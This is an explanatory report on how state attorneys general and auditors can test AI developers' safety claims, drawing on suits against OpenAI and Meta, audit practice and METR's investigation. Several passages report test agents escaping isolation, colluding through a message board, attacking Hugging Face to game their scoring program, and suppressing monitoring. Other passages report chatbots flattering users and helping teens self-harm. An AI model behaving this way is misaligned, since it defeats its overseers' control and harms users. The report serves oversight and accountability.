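| It kept the tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | It learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it, days later |
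| It monitored its models robustly | It never set up the continuous monitoring that its own framework called for | In October, it reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed safeguards during testing and broke its own policies | It has since announced tighter isolation and more monitoring, which does not concede that it broke a policy |

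The oversight claim looks like the state's strongest. If a company promises constant oversight and then has to be told about a two-day attack by the victim, a lawyer can see the problem without a machine-learning expert. OpenAI could still argue that it did monitor the tests but the monitoring failed, so the exact wording and date of each assurance will matter.

The allegation about removed safeguards is weaker on its own. Testers often switch off refusals because they learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. This is defensible if the test environment can contain the model, so the allegation largely depends on the first row of the table.

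California pleads all its facts "on information and belief", which means its lawyers believe them but do not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has ruled on any of them. Even OpenAI's acknowledgements appear in the complaint as the state's summary, and the underlying letters may contain qualifications that the state left out.

### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. By these figures, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents.

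That gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not yet show deception. The two totals may come from different dates, since a company still reviewing old logs will find more incidents each week. They may also use different definitions. "Lost control" could cover an agent that sent one forbidden web request as well as one that stole passwords, and OpenAI may have published only the serious cases. The state has to establish how OpenAI described the 27 cases. If OpenAI presented them as a selection, the larger total does not contradict its statement. The state has a much better case if readers would have taken them for a complete list and OpenAI already knew of the others.

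An incident log could settle most of this. For each incident, the state needs to know when it happened, when OpenAI recognised it, its severity rating, and why OpenAI published it or left it out. The complaint says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

It also says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire quotes the state's conclusion that the company "failed to substantially comply". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

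Both accounts could be partly right. Large companies often spend more than 47 days negotiating over a subpoena and hand over records in batches, so a thin first batch does not prove obstruction. But the incident log is easy to identify and fairly small, and a company that has already counted more than 80 incidents must have some list of them. Because California has sued, it can now also seek the log by requesting documents and testimony as a party to the lawsuit, and the judge can penalise OpenAI for holding back.

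Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and to its new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. None of this shows whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true when it made them. If the whole industry knew models might escape, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about promising containment.

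*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarises California's legal theories against OpenAI as deceptive statements and acts, unfair conduct, and public nuisance, an old doctrine for activities that endanger a community. California could win on unfairness or nuisance even if a judge found that OpenAI never misled anyone, which makes the case a less exact test of how to check public claims.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Counting each person who relied on a misleading statement could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which might cost it far more.

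### Florida's case from public material

A state can also sue without any internal records, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. In the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief.

Florida begins with OpenAI's marketing. It reproduces posts from the company's LinkedIn account that tell parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, describes advertisements about a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It says the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. In a footnote, it notes that OpenAI has since changed its description of ChatGPT's memory feature from "more helpful as you chat" to wording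 about relevant, personalised responses. The state could not have shown the original wording without a dated copy.

For the other side of the comparison, Florida relies on published research, journalism and other people's lawsuits:

| What Florida argues | Evidence it cites | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT is unreliable | A study finding errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events | The figure covers several chatbots, and the claim at issue is about one |
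| It gives poor medical help | A study in which people using AI misdiagnosed cases as often as people without it | This undercuts a promise of better diagnosis, but does not show that ChatGPT made users worse off |
| It supports teenagers' harmful ideas | A psychiatrist's test in which chatbots endorsed a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month "90% of the time" | He tested ten chatbots, so 90% means nine products, not 90% of ChatGPT's replies |
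| Its safeguards for teenagers fail | Researchers posing as 13-year-olds got plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury | They did so by August 2025, on an older product |

The last row contains the best evidence about safeguards, because the researchers tested ChatGPT itself in the relevant role. But PBS reported their work on August 6, 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5 and nearly eight weeks before it introduced parental controls. Florida compares that result with marketing its lawyers viewed in June 2026. OpenAI can reply that the test and the advertising concern different products. A paralegal could have largely answered this objection in two days by sending the same requests to the current version.

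A state can also make mistakes when it lacks access to a company's internal records. Florida says that the free version of ChatGPT has no age checks of any kind, although OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was introducing software to estimate whether a user is under 18. The software may work badly, but that would not mean ChatGPT has no age checks.

Some of Florida's most telling material comes from conversation logs, which an agency can get without the developer's help because users and their families can save a chatbot's replies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These logs show in detail how the product behaved with one person, but not how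 often it behaves that way.

Florida also used internal records that another lawsuit had made public. It quotes the private diary that OpenAI president Greg Brockman had to read to a jury in Elon Musk's case against the company. The entries discuss money, not safety, so they suggest a motive for cutting corners but don't show that anyone did. Florida will still need OpenAI's test results and staff emails to prove what the company knew about ChatGPT's risks to teenagers.

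### The eight suits of October

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and used large identical passages, but filed separately. Many of the claims resemble those in the states' teen-safety litigation against Meta, which led to a settlement in August.

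The states say that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others, according to Boone. The Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of deception about safety in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

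If eight complaints share passages, a mistake in one of those passages appears in all of them, so the complaints are not independent investigations. But sharing lawyers lets small offices sue a company they could hardly afford to sue alone. Separate filings also give the states several chances to obtain records. If one judge orders OpenAI to produce its tests of self-harm conversations, the other states will ask for the same documents, though a confidentiality order may slow them down.

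### What New Mexico proved against Meta

None of the suits against OpenAI has reached a verdict, but New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, which combined undercover testing with internal records, has reached one.

Before the state sued Meta in December 2023, state investigators opened decoy accounts on Facebook and Instagram, posing as children aged 14 or younger. According to the state, the accounts received sexual material they had shown no interest in, and dozens of adults found the supposed children and pressed them for explicit pictures. Meta called the investigation ethically compromised and accused the state of cherry-picking documents.

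The decoy accounts showed what could happen to a child, but a few accounts could not show how common it was or what Meta knew. Internal documents helped show both. In a 2021 document, Meta's staff estimated that about 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on its platforms. The jury could compare such records with executives' public assurances about safety without knowing how Instagram's software works.

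In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The maximum is $5,000 per violation, so the jurors must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. A judge decided the state's public-nuisance claim, and an order in August added $567 million. Together, the two amounts match the $942 million in judgments reported in Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The article puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the judgments equal roughly six days of profit.

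In October, PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported a later, far larger verdict against Meta for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook. At $5,000 per violation, $25 billion would require at least five million violations. Meta has good reason to challenge how the violations were counted, and a higher court may reduce the amount or overturn the verdict.

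The method should transfer well to chatbot developers, although the child-safety verdict doesn't bind courts in other states and Meta mostly carries messages that other people write, whereas ChatGPT generates its own. A decoy account with a stated age of 14 could show that a chatbot's protections for minors fail. The developer's own tests could then show how often they fail and whether its staff knew this when they advertised the protections.

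### People who come forward

Investigators can only demand records they can describe, and employees often know which records to ask for. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later worked for Instagram as a consultant, told the Senate in 2023 about an internal survey in which about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the previous week. Meta's public reports instead gave the share of views that went to content breaking its rules, which was a small fraction of 1%. Both measures could be accurate, but a parent would care much more about the survey. An outsider would hardly have known to ask for the survey, which states later cited in their lawsuits.

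Employees of AI companies have had reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then released former employees from those terms. A 2016 federal law protects people who give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime or other violation. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but neither law provides a salary to people who lose their jobs.

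A whistleblower's account needs checking like any other. An employee may have seen only one team's work or left after a quarrel. She may also bring emails with the company's lawyers, which the agency may have no right to read. A sensible investigator first has a separate lawyer go through the papers and set aside any the agency can't read, then uses the remaining ones to write a precise demand for the originals.

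### Where the comparison can fail

A company can delay an investigation for a long time. California began sending subpoenas to Facebook in 2018 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. In November 2019 the state had to ask a court to enforce its demands, partly because Facebook had refused to search the emails of its two top executives. After a delay like that, records can still prove that a company's past claim was false, but an order based on them may apply to a product that is no longer in use.

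Trade secret claims delay an agency's access to records more than they prevent it. Agencies can generally get confidential material if they agree to protect it, and the FTC regularly handles secret formulas and source code. The public loses more access than the agency does, because the agency may have to redact the most important pages of its complaint. A developer can reasonably argue that details of its filters should stay secret because they would help people evade the filters, but that argument is much weaker for a failure rate or the date of a test.

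Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to seek or give legal advice. A company may therefore ask its lawyers to commission the review of an incident and then withhold the report, but courts don't always allow this. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Privilege also never covers the underlying facts, so even if OpenAI could withhold its lawyers' analysis of 80 incidents, it would still have to answer questions about what the agents did.

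Some records will be missing. Staff may have approved a launch in a meeting without minutes, or discussed a failed test in messages that were automatically deleted. The FTC and the Justice Department updated their standard preservation letters in January 2024 to cover such messages, but sending a letter won't recover messages already deleted. A missing record can also help the agency. If a company advertised that it tested every model but has no report for one of them, it will struggle to show that it had evidence for the claim.

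Hindsight can make a normal company look reckless. Suppose staff raise 400 safety concerns in a year and one describes an accident that later happens. An investigator who starts from the accident will find that warning and wonder why the company ignored it. She should also read the other 399, or a random sample, to see how the company handled warnings that looked equally urgent at the time. The company may have made one bad judgement if it investigated nearly all of them, but if it routinely closed them unread, that practice matters more than the accident. California will face this difficulty when it assesses the signs that OpenAI allegedly missed before July, although a promise of constant oversight makes missed signs relevant even if each was easy to overlook.

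Companies can also raise free speech objections, sometimes to the demand for records itself. In 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The same year, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from four AI companies after chatbots ranked President Trump poorly on antisemitism. A developer could plausibly call that an attempt to punish an opinion. That argument would be harder to make against a request for self-harm test results, unless the attorney general had publicly linked the investigation to the chatbot's politics.

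The First Amendment may also protect the statements at issue. It doesn't protect false commercial speech, but it gives much more room to public debate, and developers' blog posts often mix commercial speech with public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court considered letters and press releases in which Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated them as commercial speech because Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to potential customers. By that reasoning, "we test our models in secure environments" is a commercial claim, while a prediction that AI will benefit humanity probably isn't. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the question. Nike settled a few months later, so no court decided whether its statements about the factories were true.

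## Relying on outside auditors and borrowed experts

An agency that obtains a developer's records may have no staff who can judge them. An agency lawyer can read an incident log but may not be able to tell whether a test of a bioweapons filter was well designed. The agency can rely on a report by an outside auditor, whom the developer has usually hired, or borrow an expert to check the evidence.

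### What an audit contains

Suppose the developer of the fictional teen chatbot answers a demand for evidence with a 40-page "Independent Safety Audit". The lawyer should look for five things in it. The criteria are the standard the auditor applied, such as declining at least 99% of self-harm requests from accounts with a stated age under 18. The scope is what she examined, such as one version of the app over one month. Access is what the developer let her see. The evidence is what she collected, including transcripts, logs and interview notes. The opinion is her conclusion and how confident she is in it. A finding that the chatbot is "safe" means very little without criteria, because readers can't tell what result would have counted as unsafe.

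Developers may offer other documents that look like audits but have fewer of these parts.

| Document | What a reader learns | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate | The company met a published standard on a certain date | Whether the standard covers the claim. ISO 42001, for example, concerns how an organisation manages AI and sets no refusal rate |
| Red-team exercise | Certain people could or couldn't break a safeguard in a set time | How often ordinary users get harmful answers, and what a more skilled team would find |
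| Consultant's letter | Someone the company paid holds an opinion | Nearly everything else, unless the letter comes with its evidence |

An attestation is easy to mistake for a full audit. In an attestation, the company's managers state in writing that they do certain things, and an outside firm reports whether it agrees. The privacy professionals' association IAPP explains that an audit uses criteria set in advance, while the privacy "assessments" in many settlements use a standard the company set for itself. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert who compared this to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert said that an assessor checks that the company has a rule requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set a weak one. For the teen chatbot, an assessor would read the developer's self-harm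 policy, while an auditor would test the app by sending it forty requests.

### PwC's good reports on Facebook

Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC over privacy charges required it to have an outside professional assess its privacy programme every two years. It chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald. PwC's report for the two years to February 2017 found that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018), the privacy group that obtained a redacted copy, notes that by then Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

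PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme described in "Management's Assertion", using criteria that Facebook's managers had written. Gray found the same approach in Google's assessments under a similar order. Those assessments covered seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Gray argues that the FTC's privacy cases usually come from problems that a company overlooked, and an assessor who starts from the managers' account will rarely find them.

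PwC may have done what its contract required, but the contract isn't public. The FTC also had some warning. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, included a caveat about makers of phones and other devices, some of which could retrieve personal data from Facebook.

The FTC wrote a much stricter order after Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty. It took effect in 2020, set detailed requirements for the privacy programme and barred the assessor from relying primarily on managers' assertions. FTC staff and the Justice Department approved Facebook's choice of assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti. Protiviti's first report, in July 2021, found that the programme's foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work is required".

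In May 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause* cited Protiviti's findings and proposed barring Meta, formerly Facebook, from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta fought the proposal. The proposal would have put heavy pressure on one consulting firm, since every gap it reported could delay launches at Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

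The stricter terms are the most likely explanation for the contrast between PwC and Protiviti, but this isn't proven because the two firms examined different programmes in different years. An agency could copy those terms in a settlement with an AI developer.

### Seals and certificates

TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it checked every holder once a year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe said this was less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated in the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

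If TRUSTe's figure is right, most seals were backed by a recent check, but visitors couldn't tell which ones weren't. The company paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each skipped check and possibly less than it saved by skipping them. Still, the case is a useful precedent. An auditor that advertises "we retest every model each year" is making a claim about its process, and an agency can demand the auditor's records as it would a developer's.

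A 2010 court order required LifeLock, which sells protection against identity theft, to keep its customers' data secure. Outside firms certified that the company met the payment-card industry's security standard, but in 2015 the FTC alleged that it had broken the order by failing to maintain reasonable security and by falsely advertising that it protected data as well as financial institutions do. LifeLock settled for $100 million.

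In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2015) thought the certificates should have counted for more. Nothing in the record showed that the certifiers were unqualified or that anyone had stolen subscribers' data. The FTC needed "clear and convincing" evidence because it was accusing LifeLock of contempt of court, and she doubted that it could produce such evidence against a company with the industry's own certificate. She also thought it unfair to punish a company for missing a standard that the order did not spell out.

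The majority replied in the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that "certifications alone will not suffice" if the agency finds evidence of security failures. It treated a certificate as important but not decisive. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the FTC filed its allegations under seal. But the majority's rule suits chatbots well. If an agency has 300 transcripts in which the teen chatbot often gives self-harm instructions, a certificate for the developer's management system does little to rebut that evidence.

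### Six questions about METR's report

A lawyer who can't judge an auditor's technical work can still ask who paid, who chose the scope, which version the auditor tested, what the auditor could and couldn't see, and who could edit the report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published most of these answers for its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The table draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

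| Question | Answer for METR's investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Who paid? | METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models |
| Who chose the scope? | OpenAI set the dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| What could the investigators see? | Over 70,000 messages and files from the agents, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers |
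| What was off limits? | They couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They agreed not to assess the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's own inquiry |
| Who could edit the report? | OpenAI could remove non-public information and comment on drafts. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions |
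| Which version did they examine? | Records from an unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters off |

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

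METR carefully checked whether it had all the relevant records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A consumer agency can run a similar check without technical skill by taking 100 complaints from the public and asking the developer to find each one in its log.

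The investigators couldn't read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that METR took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. This was an awkward way to investigate, but METR disclosed it, and three people could not have covered the material in six days without AI.

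METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with developers, a pressure that most auditors face but few are this open about. It worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

The report would give a court good evidence of what the agents did, but much less help with California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which METR had agreed not to assess. METR also answered a list of questions instead of measuring OpenAI against criteria, so its work was an investigation rather than an audit.

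### How much an auditor needs to see

Most outside evaluators get less access than METR did. They can only query a model and read its replies, as any customer can. Casper and colleagues argue that this black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. No one can try every possible input, so the result depends on what the tester thinks to ask. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

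White-box access, to the model's weights and internal activity, would give an auditor several further methods:

- She can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as calculations on open ones.
- She can look for information inside the model. Suppose she wants to know whether it flatters users by adapting to their politics. If she can't detect from its internal activity whether a user has said he is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against such flattery than a pile of even-handed replies.
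- She can train the model briefly on harmful examples to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals normally hide. This matters if criminals could steal the weights, or if the developer lets customers train the model further.

With outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents, data and internal test results, an auditor can see what the developer has already tested and spend her time on something else. She can also trace a problem to its cause, such as training data from an unrepresentative group of people.

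Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor could run her analyses through a special interface without copying the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so expert inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules already bind financial auditors, and secure hardware might eventually add further protection. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk, since rival developers keep trying to hire them. But they concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both secure and flexible enough.

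Google made a different objection while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claiming that testing a system's inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it. The claim is partly right, because a model's behaviour depends much more on its weights than on its code, but that hardly justifies withholding the weights.

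How much access an agency should pay for depends on the claim. White-box access would add little to a test of "refuses requests for self-harm instructions", because teenagers type messages rather than calculating attacks from the model's internals. If the claim is that a safeguard is "extremely difficult to break", deeper access could change the conclusion, because black-box testers who find no failures may only have run out of ideas. Even then, the agency would need a witness who could explain the internal evidence to a judge, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret much of it.

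### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The think tank AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, has proposed labelling audits by how much confidence they justify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* and give cost estimates that they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What she would probably miss | Rough cost |
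| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries with filters on and off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Any intentional concealment; staff who don't follow the policies | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some view of the model's internals, staff interviews, past incidents | Negligence; favourable results picked from many | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
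| 3 | Several years; full access | Most concealment | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they expected level 2 audits to become practical that year but thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

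An auditor at level 1 takes the company's statements "largely at face value". An agency usually gets involved because it doubts those statements, so a level 1 report is a weak defence for a developer under investigation. A level 2 audit is closer to what a consumer-protection lawyer needs, because the auditor reruns some of the developer's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one on sale. The agency could do part of this work itself, using its powers to demand documents and testimony, and hire specialists only for the technical tests.

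The paper also warns that an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the company. An auditor may establish that the main app is well controlled but never see a version with weaker filters that the developer made for a business customer. Because filters and system prompts change often, the paper recommends that audit conclusions expire automatically when the product changes significantly. A lawyer who sees "independently audited" on a web page should ask what the developer has changed since the audit.

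AVERI does not plan to sell audits itself. Fortune (2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads, which helps explain why consumer agencies struggle to build such teams. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and some employees of leading developers. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and would gain from more demand for audits. The proposal may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want evidence from other sources that the expensive levels are worth the money.

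### Audits that a law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An auditor judges whether the company met each of its duties and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information, and explain how it will respond to criticism. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

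The audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act protect independence better than the FTC's 2012 order against Facebook did, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The criteria are also vague. Platforms must take reasonable measures against "systemic risks", so auditors must decide what is reasonable, often starting from the company's own benchmarks. In the first round of reports, from late 2024, some auditors declined to reach conclusions on subjects that the European Commission was already investigating. This was cautious, but the public most needed an independent view on those subjects. The law covers X, so an auditor could examine Grok's behaviour there, but a standalone chatbot would be covered only if the Commission designated it as a large platform or search engine.

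Some American proposals would have states approve private verification organisations to check developers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate these organisations. An early version also gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits by people who said the AI had injured them. The bill stalled that year.

Such a system could suit an attorney general with no AI specialists, since he could approve skilled people and withdraw approval from those who did poor work. But he would need some expertise to recognise poor work. Developers would also prefer a lenient verifier if they could choose among several, and a certificate that gave them a legal defence would carry more weight than LifeLock's did. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that sets standards for accounting firms and inspects their work.

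### What 42 attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about chatbots that harm vulnerable users. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) says they wanted commitments by January 16, 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* adds that the companies were to meet officials from Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

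They asked for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, according to PYMNTS. The auditors would look for "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, meaning replies that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. Storyboard18 reports that the auditors could come from universities or civil society groups. Companies would have to let auditors test models before release without retaliation and publish their findings without prior approval. Fox Rothschild (2025) lists other requests, including safety tests, recall procedures and named executives responsible for the problem.

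These terms are more demanding than the ones METR later accepted, which let OpenAI remove material from METR's report. But the summaries of the letter give no criteria for when flattery counts as a failure, and the letter was only a request, which the companies could refuse without penalty.

None of the 13 companies appears to have publicly accepted audits on these terms, by the deadline or since. Several of the states that signed have gone to court instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and five of the eight states that sued in October (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter. A settlement in any of these cases could turn the request for audits into an enforceable duty. The states would then have to write the audit criteria themselves or risk getting reports like PwC's on Facebook.

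### Borrowing skilled people

An agency can also bring in experts who work for it rather than for the developer. The FTC's few technologists, for example, can tell a lawyer which records to request and join her when she interviews an engineer.

France shares its specialists among regulators. In 2020 the government set up PEReN, a small team of data scientists and other experts in digital regulation who help ministries and independent authorities, including those for competition and data protection. Sharing makes sense because a consumer authority may need a chatbot tester for only a few weeks a year. The team can also reuse tools it built for one regulator when it works for another, but the regulators have to compete for its time.

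California's privacy agency has gone further and built an audits division with a chief auditor, as Ketch's *What is a privacy tabletop exercise?* describes. In 2026 the agency announced its first sector-wide audit, of gig-work platforms. Kayo, Chong and Myers of the law firm Freshfields advise businesses in other industries to treat this as a preview. An attorney general who set up a similar division would control its scope and criteria, but would have to pay for it even in years with no AI cases.

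US states often split the cost of an expert when they investigate a company together. One specialist could review OpenAI's self-harm tests for all eight states that sued in October. Agencies can also turn to university researchers, who have sometimes already done the work, as the West Virginia University team had when regulators pursued Volkswagen. An agency should ask whether the developer has funded these researchers' work or given them free use of its models.

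Developers also offer help. In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah formed an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies know their products better than anyone and can teach an agency's staff how a filter works, but the staff should rely on someone else to determine whether it works as advertised.

Courts can appoint experts after a judgment or settlement. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government in the early 2000s, the court order created a committee of three software experts to monitor the company. Each side chose one member, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it access to source code. Monitors can be expensive. In 2013 the lawyer who monitored Apple after an antitrust case charged $1,100 an hour, and Apple spent months disputing his fees and the scope of his work.

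| Source of expertise | Who pays | Independence from the developer | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor the developer hires | Developer; $300,000 or more at AVERI's level 1 | Weak unless the agency approves the auditor and sets the criteria | May rely on what managers say |
| Invited investigator such as METR | No fee; about $400,000 of computing from OpenAI in METR's case | Moderate, because future access depends on goodwill | The developer must agree to the scope |
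| Agency technologists or a shared unit | Taxpayers | Strong | Too few people for the number of cases |
| University or private expert | The agency, or several states together | Depends on past funding and clients | Access only to what the agency can obtain |
| Court-ordered monitor | Usually the company | Strong if the monitor answers to the judge | Arrives after the case, often years after the claim |

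For the teen chatbot, the cheapest sensible plan would be to have the agency's own staff run the 300 conversations and a borrowed expert spend a few days on the test plan and the developer's report. The agency should see the expert's drafts before the developer does and have the right to read the expert's notes. It can ask for similar rights over an auditor the developer pays. Gray found wording that could serve as a template in a 2014 FTC case against Consumer Portfolio Services. That wording gave FTC staff access to the outside monitor's employees and working papers.

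## How developers can make their claims checkable

An agency needs fewer outside experts if developers write claims that someone outside the company can test. Most claims about safeguards are unclear about which product they cover, when the developer tested it and what counts as a refusal. Developers can fix much of this by adding a few sentences, and some of the rest by keeping their files.

### One vague claim, rewritten

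"Our model refuses dangerous requests" gives an investigator very little to work with. The developer of the fictional teen chatbot could replace it with this:

> On November 3, 2026, we sent 2,000 requests for self-harm instructions to version 4.2 of our phone app, from accounts with a stated age of 13 to 17 and default settings. The app gave some or all of the instructions 18 times (0.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.4%). Every request was in English and opened a new conversation. Refusals fail more often after about 30 messages. A university clinic wrote the requests and scored the replies for a fixed fee.

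| Part of the claim | What it says | What an agency can now do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product and version | Phone app 4.2, ages 13 to 17, default settings | Open the same kind of account, or ask for 4.2 if a newer version has replaced it |
| Date | November 3, 2026 | Check that the test came before the advertisement, and ask what has changed since |
| Request set | 2,000 self-harm requests in English, one per conversation | Demand the set, and write new requests of the same kind |
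| Failure | Some or all of the instructions | Score replies by the same rule |
| Rate and interval | 0.9%, from 0.6% to 1.4% | Compare it with the agency's own count |
| Known exceptions | Conversations longer than about 30 messages | Test long conversations, and demand the developer's figures for them |
| Who checked | A university clinic, for a fixed fee | Interview the clinic's staff and read the contract |

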